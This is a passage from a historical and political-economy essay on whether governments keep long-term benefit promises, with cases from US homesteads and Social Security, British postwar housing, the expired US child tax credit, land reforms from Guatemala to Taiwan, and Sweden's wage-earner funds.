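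Much of this land had belonged to Native peoples, and the government kept its promise to the settlers partly by breaking treaties that had reserved some of it for those peoples. After a war with the Dakota in Minnesota in 1862, Congress cancelled its treaties with them, expelled them, and opened their reservation to settlers. From 1887 it divided many other reservations into family plots and sold much of the remaining land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty without the tribe's consent. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

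This suggests that governments keep promises that take little from powerful people, which is a simpler explanation than constituencies. The homesteads came at the expense of people with almost no influence in Washington. Tariffs paid for the pensions, spreading the cost thinly over everyone who bought protected goods. Skocpol points out that the tariffs fell hardest on southern farmers, who did not vote Republican. By contrast, General Sherman's settlers were on land that planters wanted back, and the president sided with the planters.

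The explanation works well for land but less well for cash, because pensions for former slaves could have come out of the same tariff revenue without taking anyone's farm. Southern landowners might still have objected, because many kept workers loyal by helping them in sickness and old age, and a monthly cheque would have made that help less valuable. So House's movement had powerful opponents and few voters to support it.

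### A pension that workers would feel they had earned

Social Security, the old-age pension that Congress created in 1935, is a better test because it cost employers money and many of them hated it. The sociologist Domhoff writes that the Chamber of Commerce opposed the law from the start and that very rich conservatives were still trying to undermine it in 2013. Workers and employers each pay a tax on wages, which the government began collecting in 1937, three years before the first monthly pensions.

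President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the tax for political reasons. In the version quoted in the National Archives' *Congress and the New Deal*, he said in 1941 that the contributions gave workers a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. The remark first appeared in print in 1958, according to the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re*, a note on its origins.

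Roosevelt was wrong that paying the payroll tax gave workers a legal right to their pensions. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of a man it had deported for having once belonged to the Communist Party. He had paid the tax for years, but the Court held that this gave him no property right in the benefits, so his claim was much weaker than a homesteader's title to land.

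The political right to a Social Security pension has held up better. Skocpol describes how officials deliberately called the taxes "contributions" and presented the pensions as earned, although current workers' taxes pay for them and low earners get relatively more. The 1935 Act also gave the states money to support poor children in families without a breadwinner. Recipients had paid no special tax for this aid, and many voters came to see it as a handout. In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to prices, while programmes for the poor lost ground to inflation. In 1996 it abolished the children's programme, by then called Aid to Families with Dependent Children.

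The comparison does not show that contributions made the difference, because pensioners were also more numerous than welfare recipients and included the middle class, and racial hostility helped turn voters against welfare. Like welfare, Medicaid, which provides health care for the poor, requires no contributions, but it has lasted because state governors and others defend it. Union veterans had paid no special tax, but voters accepted that they had earned their pensions by fighting.

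Pierson has another explanation. Each generation of workers pays for the pensions of the one before, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents and for itself. He thinks this helped stop Ronald Reagan from restructuring Social Security in the 1980s. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher was able to move many people into private pensions because the state's earnings-related scheme was too new to have created the same problem.

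Not every part of the 1935 plan lasted. Congress had meant to build a large reserve from the payroll tax, but within four years it had largely abandoned this and paid pensions out of current taxes instead, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Nobody was yet living on the reserve. In 1983, when the system was short of money, Congress also cut the pensions themselves. It delayed an increase for existing pensioners by six months, but raised the retirement age only for people then 45 or younger, the first of whom did not turn 65 until 2003.

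## Benefits that end unless someone renews them

Social Security pensions are paid every month without new legislation, so Congress had to vote to cut them in 1983. Other benefits stop unless legislators act, either because they have an expiry date or because they need a new vote every year, as Alaska's oil dividend does. Opponents can end these benefits by blocking a majority for renewal, without having to propose a cut or vote for one.

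An expiry date matters most where several bodies must agree. Leaving aside vetoes that Congress overrides, an American law needs the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each is as likely as not to favour a benefit, independently of the others. A permanent benefit then has a seven in eight chance of surviving, because repeal requires all three to oppose it. A benefit that has reached its expiry date has only a one in eight chance, because renewal requires all three to favour it. Real parties vote together, which narrows the gap. If one party controlled all three bodies and voted as a block, both kinds of benefit would have an even chance of surviving.

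### How small risks add up

A pledge meant to last a generation can be reversed in any year. If the chance of reversal is 5% a year, the chance that the pledge lasts 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 1% a year, it is about 82%.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Still in place after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
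| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0% |

If a benefit comes up for renewal every five years and has an 80% chance of being renewed each time, it has a 41% chance of lasting through four renewals. To be as likely to survive as a permanent law with a 1% yearly risk of repeal, it would need about a 95% chance at each renewal.

### Homes for heroes, 1918 to 1924

On November 12, 1918, the day after the armistice, the British prime minister David Lloyd George called an election and promised "habitations fit for the heroes who have won the war", according to the University of Birmingham's *Reflections on the 100th Anniversary of the Addison Act*. The Treasury resisted paying for them. Lund's *The housing crisis as the long-term casualty of austerity politics, 1918-2018* describes how Lloyd George told his cabinet in 1919 that three-quarters of Europe might soon turn Bolshevik, and that Britain would hold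 out only if its people believed the government was doing something for them. The Treasury gave way, and the government planned 500,000 houses in three years.

Under the UK's *Housing, Town Planning, &c. Act 1919*, local councils would build houses and bear any losses up to what a local tax of a penny in the pound could raise. The state would pay the rest, but only for schemes that the ministry had approved and that councils finished within a set period, and only with money that Parliament provided. The deadline was July 31, 1922, according to Hansard (1921), the official record of parliamentary debates.

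The programme did not get that far. Between April 1920 and April 1921 output fell by 15% and unemployment rose from 2% to 12%. Houses cost about £1,000 each, up from £400 in 1913, and a newspaper owner's Anti-Waste League made the responsible minister, Christopher Addison, its main target. In July 1921 Addison's successor as health minister, Sir Alfred Mond, limited the programme to 176,000 houses, the number for which the ministry had already approved tenders, as The Spectator (1921) reported. Addison resigned from the government, saying it had betrayed solemn pledges, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Motion of Censure* (1921).

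Lloyd George assured the House of Commons that there would not be "a single house the less built". A year later the number of men building subsidised houses had fallen from 148,026 to 66,651, according to figures in Hansard (1922) that Mond did not dispute. (Another member pointed out that each house now took fewer men.)

The government had stopped because houses were expensive, but it did not start again when they became cheaper. Asked to approve more than 176,000 houses, Mond cited falling prices as a reason to hope that the state would not need to help at all, according to Hansard's *Housing construction*. In June 1922 the MP Trevelyan Thomson claimed that the cost of a house had dropped from £1,100 to under £300. He asked whether the government could now finish all 500,000 for the £10 million a year that the Geddes committee on spending cuts had expected the smaller programme to cost.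 Mond said he did not think so (Hansard, 1922). Thomson opposed the cuts and may have picked a low figure, since Lund puts the cost at £600 when the subsidy ended. Still, Mond's answers suggest that he wanted the state out of housing whatever the price of a house.

By February 1924 councils had completed 168,430 houses under the Act, about a third of the number planned, and the Treasury expected to lose £7.7 million a year on them (both figures from Hansard, 1924). UK Parliament's *Council housing* puts the total at 213,000, which probably includes subsidised houses put up by private builders.

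The deadline did less damage than the need for approval. Each house needed separate approval from the ministry, so ministers could end the programme by approving no more, though they did pay for the houses they had already approved. *The housing question*, a book from the time, quotes the Conservative MP Sir Frederick Banbury, who said that the government had a contract with people who had bought war savings, but had only made promises about houses. The book replies that ministers had made those promises in the House of Commons, and asks why undertakings to property owners were debts of honour when those to workers were not. Banbury's distinction was unfair, but it describes quite accurately who got what. Councils with approved tenders had something like a contract, which families still waiting for a house lacked.

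But those families could vote, because Parliament had extended the vote in 1918 to nearly all men and many women. In March 1923 the Conservatives, who now governed alone, lost three by-elections in places where housing was a major issue. They brought in a new, smaller building subsidy that year. Labour took office in 1924 and introduced its own grants to councils, which lasted until 1933. The new subsidies restored part of the promise, though Shelter's *Council housing is the bedrock of the future* notes that the later houses were typically smaller and plainer.

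### Six monthly payments

In March 2021, during the Covid pandemic, Congress raised the child tax credit for that year only, from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. It also made the full amount available to families with little or no income, who had previously received less or nothing. The Treasury estimated that the larger credit reached about 88% of American children. Families could receive half of it in six monthly payments starting in July.

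In November the House passed a bill to continue the larger credit for another year. The Senate was evenly split, so the Democrats needed all 50 of their senators, and in December Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support the bill. His refusal stopped the payments because the March law had an end date; under a permanent law, they would have continued without a new bill.

The Economic Policy Institute's *The end of key U.S. public assistance measures pushed millions of people* shows a large change in the number of children in poverty under the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts tax credits and benefits as income.

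| Year | Children in poverty | Support for families |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.25 million | Credit of up to $2,000 |
| 2020 | 7.20 million | Same credit, plus emergency relief |
| 2021 | 3.83 million | Credit of up to $3,600, plus emergency relief |
| 2022 | 8.98 million | Credit of up to $2,000, most relief over |

Under the Supplemental Poverty Measure, the US child poverty rate fell from 12.6% in 2019 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022. The expanded Child Tax Credit was not the only cause. Child Trends' *5 million more children experienced poverty in 2022 than in 2021* notes that stimulus payments, unemployment benefits and food assistance had also grown temporarily. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that the larger credit helped lift close to 3 million children out of poverty in 2021. If so, its expiry can account for a little over half of the next year's rise of 5.15 million.

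Congress sometimes renews benefits that have an end date. The $2,000 child tax credit came from a 2017 tax law and would have lapsed after 2025, but in 2025 Congress made it permanent and raised it slightly. The increase that Congress let lapse had gone mostly to poorer families, while the one it renewed went mainly to families with enough earnings to qualify.

### Compensation for imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1962 to pay for retraining workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition and to give them an income while they studied. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Why did Congress let this successful job retraining program expire* puts the cost at about $750 million a year. That is roughly $7,000 for each of the estimated 107,000 workers the programme covered in 2021.

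Congress last renewed the programme in 2015, together with trade promotion authority, which allows a president to bring trade agreements to Congress for a vote without amendments. Congress had long paired the two, because members who wanted trade deals could win votes by agreeing to help workers the deals would hurt. The authority expired in July 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and there was little pressure in Washington to renew it. The assistance then reverted to narrower rules for a year. From July 1, 2022, the government could no longer certify new groups of workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*.

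The Department of Labor said ending Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. People who lost their jobs after June 30, 2022 got no help from it, even if the government had already accepted that imports were hurting their workplace. By the end of September 2023, only 3,110 people were still receiving help, according to the fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

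Trade agreements that Congress had approved under the expired authority stayed in force, because they no longer needed it once they were law. Workers therefore still faced the competition after losing the compensation. Members of Congress have tried to revive the programme, including with the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026). A 2025 Senate bill would have set another expiry date, December 31, 2031.

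The programme lasted 60 years through many renewals, so it is weak evidence that expiry dates quickly end benefits. It is better evidence that a benefit with an end date can depend on a bargain about something else, and can disappear when one side no longer needs that bargain.

### How long laws usually last

These three cases may give too gloomy a picture, because in each one the government cut back its promise or let it lapse. Larger studies find that most policies last.

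The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900. Measures that win 50.5% of the vote should be much like those that win 49.5%, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of passing. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. If nobody restored repealed measures, 80% after a century would mean a yearly repeal risk of about 0.2%.

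Federal programmes are less secure than people think. The political scientists Christopher Berry and William Howell followed 2,059 programmes created between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, in each of its first ten years a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, including a 1% chance of ending outright. At those rates, about 10% would end within a decade, and more than a third would end or change substantially. Programmes were at greater risk after the other party took control of Congress. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, says that people think programmes are immortal because they look only at survivors such as Social Security.

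Programmes are less likely to end after about ten years. The University of Chicago's summary suggests that this is because interest groups and officials have had time to build up around them, an effect known as policy feedback. But some of the effect could come from weak programmes ending first. Suppose half of all programmes have a 9% yearly risk of ending and half have a 1% risk, and neither risk changes. The average risk is 5% at the start. After 20 years most of the risky programmes have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.3%, although no programme has become safer. Someone designing a new pledge therefore can't assume that it will be safe if it lasts ten years.

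Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies create their own support over time. He thinks they last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Policies that drew more interest afterwards were less likely to last, and the same seemed true of policies that legislators could adjust by degrees, such as taxes. Much of the difference between his results and the three cases arises because a permanent law stays in force when people stop paying attention, while a temporary one lapses. Emergency promises are also often new, expensive and prominent, and all three would tend to make them less likely to last.

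### Whether crises leave anything behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that emergencies make government permanently larger. According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, governments gave up much, but not all, of what they had taken on in wartime, so each crisis left government larger than before. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. *Crises and government* (2018) found a similar pattern after currency crises, with governments larger after five years and larger still after ten.

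The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, objects that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. Cowen's examples show that government can grow without a crisis, but not whether crises speed up that growth.

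Even if Higgs is right, a ratchet in total spending does not protect any particular promise. A government can end a war with higher taxes, more officials and wider powers, and still cancel the houses it promised to soldiers. In Britain the cuts of 1921 ended the housing programme, but the idea that housing was a national responsibility survived, and later governments used it to justify new subsidies on worse terms. The expanded US child tax credit left no similar legacy, as the number of poor children returned almost to its 2019 level.

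### The case for an expiry date

Supporters of a benefit often accept an end date because they can't get a permanent law. Scheffler (2024) calls this an "enactment-entrenchment tradeoff", meaning that a concession that helps a law pass may make the law easier to undo. He uses it to help explain why Congress and the courts repealed or scaled back several major parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The one-year increase in the child tax credit cost roughly $100 billion, while a permanent increase would have cost well over $1 trillion over ten years. Some senators who voted for the one-year increase would probably have rejected a permanent one.

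Whether to accept a one-year law instead of trying for a permanent one depends on the odds of passage, renewal and repeal. Over the first 20 years, a permanent law with a 1% yearly risk of repeal would provide about 18 years of payments on average, while a one-year law with an even chance of renewal each time would provide about two. A one-year law that is sure to pass is therefore better only if the permanent law has less than about an 11% chance of passing. If the one-year law had a 90% chance of renewal each time, it would provide nearly nine years of payments, and the threshold would rise to about 48%.

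These sums give every year equal weight, but money can matter much more during an emergency. If supporters had pushed for a permanent credit in 2021 and failed, millions more children might have been poor during the pandemic. Supporters may also have hoped that parents would defend the payments once they had them, but parents had little time to organise in six months.

Expiry dates also let legislators drop policies that do not work, which matters especially in a crisis, when governments write laws quickly and without much evidence. Freitas-Groff's results strengthen the case for expiry dates. He concludes that many policies stay in force, or remain unadopted, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* says that Congress rarely evaluates many programmes. It supports a bipartisan commission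 to examine them periodically and recommend which to keep, reorganise or end.

Legislators could hold this kind of review by requiring a vote on a benefit every ten years, say, and letting payments continue unless a majority votes to end them. Congress already does something similar by accident. The National Taxpayers Union notes that many programmes still receive money after their legal authority has expired, because Congress keeps including them in its spending bills. Trade Adjustment Assistance did not have that protection, because the 2015 law barred new applicants once the date had passed.

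## Land reforms abroad and the fate of the former owners

Trade Adjustment Assistance ended because nobody renewed it. A land reform, in which a government takes farmland from large owners and gives or sells it to people who work it, cannot end that way. Once families are farming the land, reversing the reform means removing them, and the former owners have the strongest reason to try. How long a reform lasts may therefore depend on how much power it leaves those owners. They got back all or part of what they had lost in Guatemala, Chile and Spain, but not in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

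### Guatemala, Chile and Spain

Jacobo Arbenz, an army officer, won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950. In 1952 his Decree 900 let the government take unused land from large estates. Gleijeses (2009), in *The Agrarian Reform of Jacobo Arbenz*, cites American embassy reports that 100,000 families received land within eighteen months, with little violence. TIME's *GUATEMALA*, written just after Arbenz fell, gives a lower figure of 83,275 recipients and puts the redistributed land at 1.6 million acres, a fifth of the country's arable area. Most recipients got lifetime use of a plot rather than ownership.

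Guatemala's government offered owners long-term bonds for the value they had declared for tax. LIFE's *The Red Outpost in Central America* (1953) reports that the largest owner, the American company United Fruit, lost 234,000 acres and then another 174,000, and refused the payment as far too low. The two losses together were about a quarter of the total acreage TIME reported.

In June 1954 a small force under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas invaded Guatemala with CIA support. Arbenz resigned when his officers would not fight for him. Castillo Armas suspended the reform, and within about two years the former owners had recovered nearly all the private land it had taken. He also introduced a much smaller programme, which TIME praised for giving outright possession where Arbenz had kept a state claim on the land. The new owners still could not sell for 25 years without the government's consent.

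Chile's reform was larger and slower. Under two elected presidents, the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei and the Socialist Salvador Allende, the state took 5,809 farms covering almost 10 million hectares, about 59% of the country's farmland (Valdés and Foster 2014, *The Agrarian Reform Experiment in Chile*). By March 1973 the reform covered 54,924 families, according to a government count reprinted in the collection *Chile*. Owners received between 1% and 10% of the assessed value in cash and the rest in bonds that ran for up to 30 years, at 3% interest and with no adjustment for inflation. Inflation passed 500% in 1973, a rate at which money loses five-sixths of its value in a year. Valdés and Foster cite an estimate that the compensation was worth about a tenth of the land's value.

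The army overthrew Allende in September 1973. By 1978 the military government had returned 29% of the expropriated area to its former owners. Food First's *Agrarian Reform and Counter-Reform in Chile*, a hostile account by an advocacy group, adds that some owners could claim the best land on a settlement if they gave up the compensation the state still owed them. The government gave 31% of the area to settlers, mostly as small private farms, and this land had about 52% of the productive capacity of everything the state had taken. But the government also cut the settlers' credit, and Riesco Roche (2025), in *La reforma agraria en Chile vista desde el caso español*, finds that medium and large owners held half of the land the settlers had received about a decade after the coup. If so, the settlers ended up with roughly a quarter of the productive capacity that Frei and Allende had expropriated.

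In Spain, the Second Republic passed its land reform in September 1932. *The economic viability of land redistribution* (Carmona and Simpson, 2026) counts only 7,000 peasants settled by the end of 1933. The right won the election in November 1933, and in 1935 its majority passed a law that turned the settlements into temporary occupations. The left returned to power in February 1936. Peasants invaded estates across the south-west, and the government legalised the invasions, settling 110,921 people on 572,035 hectares in a few months and promising the owners rent. Riesco Roche puts the total at about 100,000 families on 700,000 hectares. In July part of the army rebelled, and the civil war began.

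During the war peasants and unions took over far more land, for a total of about 6.3 million hectares. Barciela's *La contrarreforma agraria y la política de colonización del primer franquismo, 1936-1959* traces what happened to it after General Franco's victory. Official bodies returned 456,523 hectares, or 7%, by legal process, and the state kept 11 farms. Barciela concludes that the owners retook the rest themselves, since the settlers could not have stayed. Many owners also took the settlers' crops, animals and tools, and some entered the villages with Franco's troops. An official who had run the programme told a state council in 1943 that even some of the legal returns began with owners threatening the settlers until they left.

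Franco's side had also promised land reform. It was in the programme of the Falange, the fascist party in his coalition, and in March 1938 his agriculture minister, a Falangist, pledged not to return the seized estates until the new reform was ready. The result was a scheme to buy land from owners who wanted to sell. Meanwhile, landlords were evicting the families of Franco's own soldiers for falling behind on rent while the men were at the front. The minister drafted a rule to stop the evictions, but the government rejected it.

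### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

The American army occupied Japan after Japan's defeat in 1945 and pressed the Japanese parliament into passing a land reform the following year. The state bought all the rented land of landlords who lived elsewhere, and all but about one hectare of the rented land of those who lived in the village (more in the northern island of Hokkaido). It sold about 1.9 million hectares to more than 4 million tenant families. The price was fixed before the worst of the post-war inflation, so landlords, who were paid in bonds, ended up with almost nothing for their land, and tenants got their farms nearly free.

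The Chinese Nationalists carried out Taiwan's land reform after fleeing to the island in 1949, when they lost the civil war to the Communists. They first capped rents and sold public land, much of it formerly Japanese. In 1953 they bought about 139,000 hectares from landlords and sold it to some 195,000 families. The price was two and a half times the yearly harvest. Landlords received 70% of it in bonds payable in rice and sweet potatoes, which protected the bonds' value from inflation, and 30% in shares of four state companies.

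In South Korea, the American military government sold about 200,000 hectares of formerly Japanese land to its tenants in 1948. The new republic then bought and resold roughly 300,000 more under a 1949 law, mostly during the Korean War. Together, the two stages reached perhaps a million families. The government owed landlords bonds worth one and a half times the yearly harvest, payable over five years, but wartime inflation destroyed most of their value.

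| Reform | Land (hectares) | Families | What owners received | Who stood behind it | Returned to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | 0.65 million | 83,000–100,000 | Bonds at tax value | Elected government, with the US against it | Nearly all |
| Chile, 1965–73 | 10 million | 55,000 | About a tenth of the value | Elected governments, then opposed by the army | 29% |
| Spain, 1932–39 | 6.3 million, mostly in wartime | About 110,000 by mid-1936 | Rent or bonds in law, little in the war | Elected government, defeated in the war | Nearly all |
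| Japan, 1946–50 | 1.9 million | Over 4 million | Bonds ruined by inflation | American occupation | None |
| Taiwan, 1953 | 0.14 million | 195,000 | Crop bonds and shares | Nationalist army, American aid | None |
| South Korea, 1948–50s | 0.5 million | Perhaps a million | Bonds ruined by inflation | American occupation, then the new republic | None |

### Rulers who break with landowners

These six fit a wider pattern. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus collected data on land reform across countries and found that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies do. Many thinkers since Aristotle have expected democracies to redistribute more, because the poor have votes.

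Albertus explains why in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of the same book. Large redistribution is likely when rulers have split from the landed elite and few institutions, such as courts and second chambers, can block them. Pressure from the countryside makes it more likely. A general who came to power without the landlords' help has less to lose by taking their estates, and may gain, because landlords are rivals who could fund his overthrow. A president whose party depends on landowners has no motive to take their land and usually lacks the votes.

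Europe between the world wars gives some support to the point about institutions. Carmona and Simpson list eleven countries besides Spain that carried out a land reform around that time, and they follow Albertus in classifying each reform as major or minor. Of the eight countries where institutions put few constraints on the government, seven had a major reform. Finland and Italy, where the constraints were strong, had minor reforms, as did Spain. Ireland was the only country with strong constraints to have a major one. The comparison is weakened by the fact that most of the weakly constrained governments had also just come through a war or a revolution and could take land from defeated foreign aristocrats. Spain had stayed neutral in the First World War, and its landowners kept their influence.

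Albertus explains why reforms happen, but whether they last is a separate question. Arbenz had broken with the landowners as completely as the Nationalists in Taiwan had, and he moved faster. His reform fell because the next ruler was an ally of the landowners, while in Taiwan the same party stayed in power for decades.

The institutions that protect an existing benefit from repeal also make it harder to take land from its original owners. They did little to help the recipients in Chile, where the army closed Congress.

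### Whether the owners had been removed or paid off

Generous compensation does not explain why some land reforms lasted. Landlords in Japan and Korea, where reform lasted, did about as badly as those in Chile, where it did not and where landlords received bonds worth a tenth of their land. Only Taiwan paid in something that held its value, and even there the price was low.

Paying landlords well can work, though, and Ireland is the best example. Under an act of 1903 the British government helped Irish tenants buy their farms, paying landlords the equivalent of 25 years' rent plus a 12% bonus. A landlord with £100 a year in rents would have received £2,800, which brought in £98 a year at 3.5% interest, so he had little reason to resist. But Carmona and Simpson stress that a rich state backed the bonds, and that the landlords were politically isolated because they were mostly Protestants with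 Catholic tenants. Spain could not have afforded these terms.

The lasting reforms did not drive out the owners either, except for the Japanese who left Korea and Taiwan. Most landlords stayed in or near their villages with a house, some land and a better education than their neighbours, but they had lost access to people with power. In Japan, the occupation had disbanded the army and barred many wartime leaders from office. In Taiwan, the Nationalists came from the mainland and owed the local landlords nothing, and in 1947 their troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese, including many members of the island's leading families. The American South also had a federal army of occupation, but the president handed the land back, so occupation alone was not enough to make redistribution last.

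Owners in the other three countries still had powerful allies. Chile's landowners had a strong national association, and some of them formed armed groups that fought over occupied farms. Spanish landowners helped build the party that gutted the reform in 1935 and then backed the military revolt. In Guatemala, the owner that lost the most was a company from the country that organised the coup.

This explanation can become circular, since owners who win will always look as though they had powerful friends. It is more informative to look at the owners' influence before the outcome. Spanish owners were already getting laws passed in 1935, a year before the coup. Japanese landlords also organised after the occupation ended, but they asked for money. In 1965 parliament voted them an extra payment, and the tenants kept the farms. By then the governing party depended on the former tenants, who were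 a large bloc of voters.

### Whether a threat stayed in place

Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that a recurring threat can sustain a promise, and for the three lasting reforms that threat was communism. The Communist government in China was preparing to take Taiwan. North Korea had given its peasants free land in 1946, and when its army overran most of the South in the summer of 1950, it began to do the same there. A government in Seoul that returned farms to landlords would have pushed peasants toward the Communists.

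Fear of communism was just as strong in Guatemala and Chile, but there it worked against the reforms. LIFE told its readers that "the Reds" had egged on the Guatemalan government to seize United Fruit's land. In the early 1960s the United States encouraged land reform in Chile as part of an aid programme meant to stop the Cuban revolution from spreading. It later worked against Allende, whose reform it saw as a step toward communism. Anti-communists had handed out the land in East Asia, but the reformers in Guatemala and Chile had communist allies, so owners could present taking the land back as a defence against revolution.

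American policy also depended on whose land it was. Within a few years, the United States pushed through the reforms in Japan and Korea and helped to end one in Guatemala. The land in Japan and Korea belonged to a defeated enemy or to people with no influence in Washington, much like the Native land that went to homesteaders.

The communist threat explains the early years of the East Asian land reforms better than the later years. In Japan, the threat had faded by the 1990s at the latest, yet nobody tried to return the landlords' land. Their children had moved into other work, and farmland had become a small part of the national wealth. A threat may need to last only until the former owners have more to gain from other work than from trying to recover their land.

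### Land without title

Recipients in the lasting reforms also had stronger rights to the land. Tenants in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea bought their farms and became owners, with restrictions on selling and renting. In Guatemala most recipients had lifetime use, and in Spain the settlements of 1936 were temporary. In Chile the state agency kept the title to most of the settlements, so the generals could decide what to do with that land as state property, without having to take legal ownership from its occupants.

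According to the publisher of *Property without Rights*, Albertus's 2021 book, major land reforms in the past century took place in more than a third of the world's countries and affected over a billion people, but seldom gave them complete property rights. Albertus thinks this is usually deliberate. A farmer without title cannot mortgage the land to a bank, and must go to the government for credit, seed or permission to rent out a field. The government can then easily reward loyal villages and withhold help from disloyal ones. Albertus (2021) writes in a newspaper article that most authoritarian governments would rather control rural people than see them thrive. In Mexico, for example, families on the communal farms that the revolution created could not legally sell or mortgage their plots until 1992, and the party that had given them the land governed for most of the century.

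When people depend on the government that gave them land, that government can also take it back. China's Communists divided the landlords' fields among the peasants around 1950 and had merged them into collectives by the end of the decade, without returning anything to the former owners. Albertus argues in *Property without Rights* that weak property rights contributed to the famine that followed.

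Chile fits less well, because an elected government withheld title there. Frei's officials had described the collective settlements as a stage of three to five years, after which each family could have its own farm. By the end of his term, 254 of the 826 settlements had completed the transition, and the agency had divided up only 77. Felipe Amunátegui, Frei's deputy agriculture minister, admitted in 1993 that those in charge had never wanted individual owners. Some believed in collective farming, and others thought small farms inefficient. These motives match two of the rival explanations that Albertus (2020) discusses in *The Political Origins of the Property Rights Gap*, left-wing ideology and competing goals of the state. The third, a state too weak to survey and register land, would fit Spain, whose officials lacked basic figures on who farmed what.

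Whatever the motive, the settlers were vulnerable. Valdés and Foster report that they preferred individual titles, which the military government could offer. It created about 50,000 small private farms, giving many former settlers a stake in the new order. A title can stop a landlord or a minister from taking a farm, but the sales that followed show that it does not stop the owner from selling when there is no credit to plant the next crop.

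### What this means for democracies

Uncomfortably, elected governments made the three reforms that did not last, while those that did owe much to an occupying army and an exiled dictatorship. Carmona and Simpson, citing earlier work, credit the American occupation with much of the success in all three Asian countries. That claim is too strong for Taiwan, which the Americans never occupied, though they paid for and advised on the reform there. South Korea is also a mixed case, because an elected assembly passed the law of 1949 after the Americans had sold the formerly Japanese-owned land.

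The evidence is too weak to conclude that democracies cannot carry out lasting land reform. Guatemala's elected government gave land to about 100,000 families in a year and a half, and soldiers, not voters, reversed the reforms there and in Chile. The six cases therefore show autocrats destroying reforms as well as making lasting ones, which a count of successes alone would miss. Spain is the partial exception, since an elected parliament had weakened the reform before the army rebelled.

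Keeping a reform may also require different conditions from making one. An outside power broke the hold of Japan's landlords, but Japan has been a democracy ever since. In 1952, the year the occupation ended, its parliament passed a law making the new limits on landholding permanent, though it could have started to bring the landlords back.

Elected governments, unlike occupiers, have to worry about the votes of people who get nothing. Albertus and Schouela (2025), in *When Redistribution Backfires Politically*, found that Portugal's land reform of the 1970s cost the reformers support where many people were eligible and few received land. Spain had the same trouble. Many settlers of 1936 took over fields that small tenants were already farming, which gave the large owners allies among people with almost as little land as the settlers. In Chile, only permanent workers who headed families could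 join an estate's settlement. Hired labourers did about 30% of the work there but had no share in the profits, so when the soldiers came, many of the rural poor had no farm to defend.

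## Public funds that were abolished, cut or kept

A public fund can own company shares on behalf of a whole population, so it can include people whom a land reform leaves out, such as Chile's hired labourers. This makes such funds the closest historical parallel to the funds politicians now propose for AI profits.

A fund's principal is the assets it owns, and its payout is the money it pays people each year. Suppose a fund owns $100 billion in shares and pays out $4 billion a year. If a new government sells the shares and spends the money, the payout ends for good. If the government keeps the shares but spends the $4 billion on something else, people lose just as much that year, but the fund looks untouched.

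Who owns the principal also matters. A state or a trade union can own it for a group whose members have no personal claim to any part of it, or each person can own an account or certificate in their own name.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

From the 1950s, Swedish unions and employers set wages centrally, and the main union confederation, LO, wanted weak firms to pay the same increases as strong exporters. Weak firms shed workers, and the state helped those workers find jobs elsewhere. Strong firms could have paid more than the agreed wage, and unions thought the difference was adding to those firms' profits. In 1975 LO's chief economist, Rudolf Meidner, proposed giving workers, as a group, a share of those profits.

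*From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022) uses the funds' own archives to trace Meidner's plan and what became of it. Under the plan, firms with more than 50 or 100 employees would have issued new shares each year, worth 10% to 20% of their profits, to funds run by unions. The firms would have kept their cash, but the old shareholders would have owned a shrinking part of them. If a firm earned 10% a year on its capital and issued shares worth a fifth of its profits, the funds would gain about 2% of its value a year and have a majority after about 35 years. At a 15% return, they would have a majority after about 24 years. *Why no socialism in Sweden?*, in New Politics, gives a similar range of 20 to 35 years. "We want to deprive the old capital owners of their power," Meidner told a union magazine.

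LO's congress endorsed the plan in 1976. The Social Democratic leaders thought it too radical and an electoral liability, and over the next few years they and LO weakened it. In 1983 parliament set up five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market. The money came from a 0.2% payroll charge and a 20% tax on company profits above 500,000 kronor, and these payments were to end in 1990. Unions had seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could control more than 8% of the votes in a listed company.

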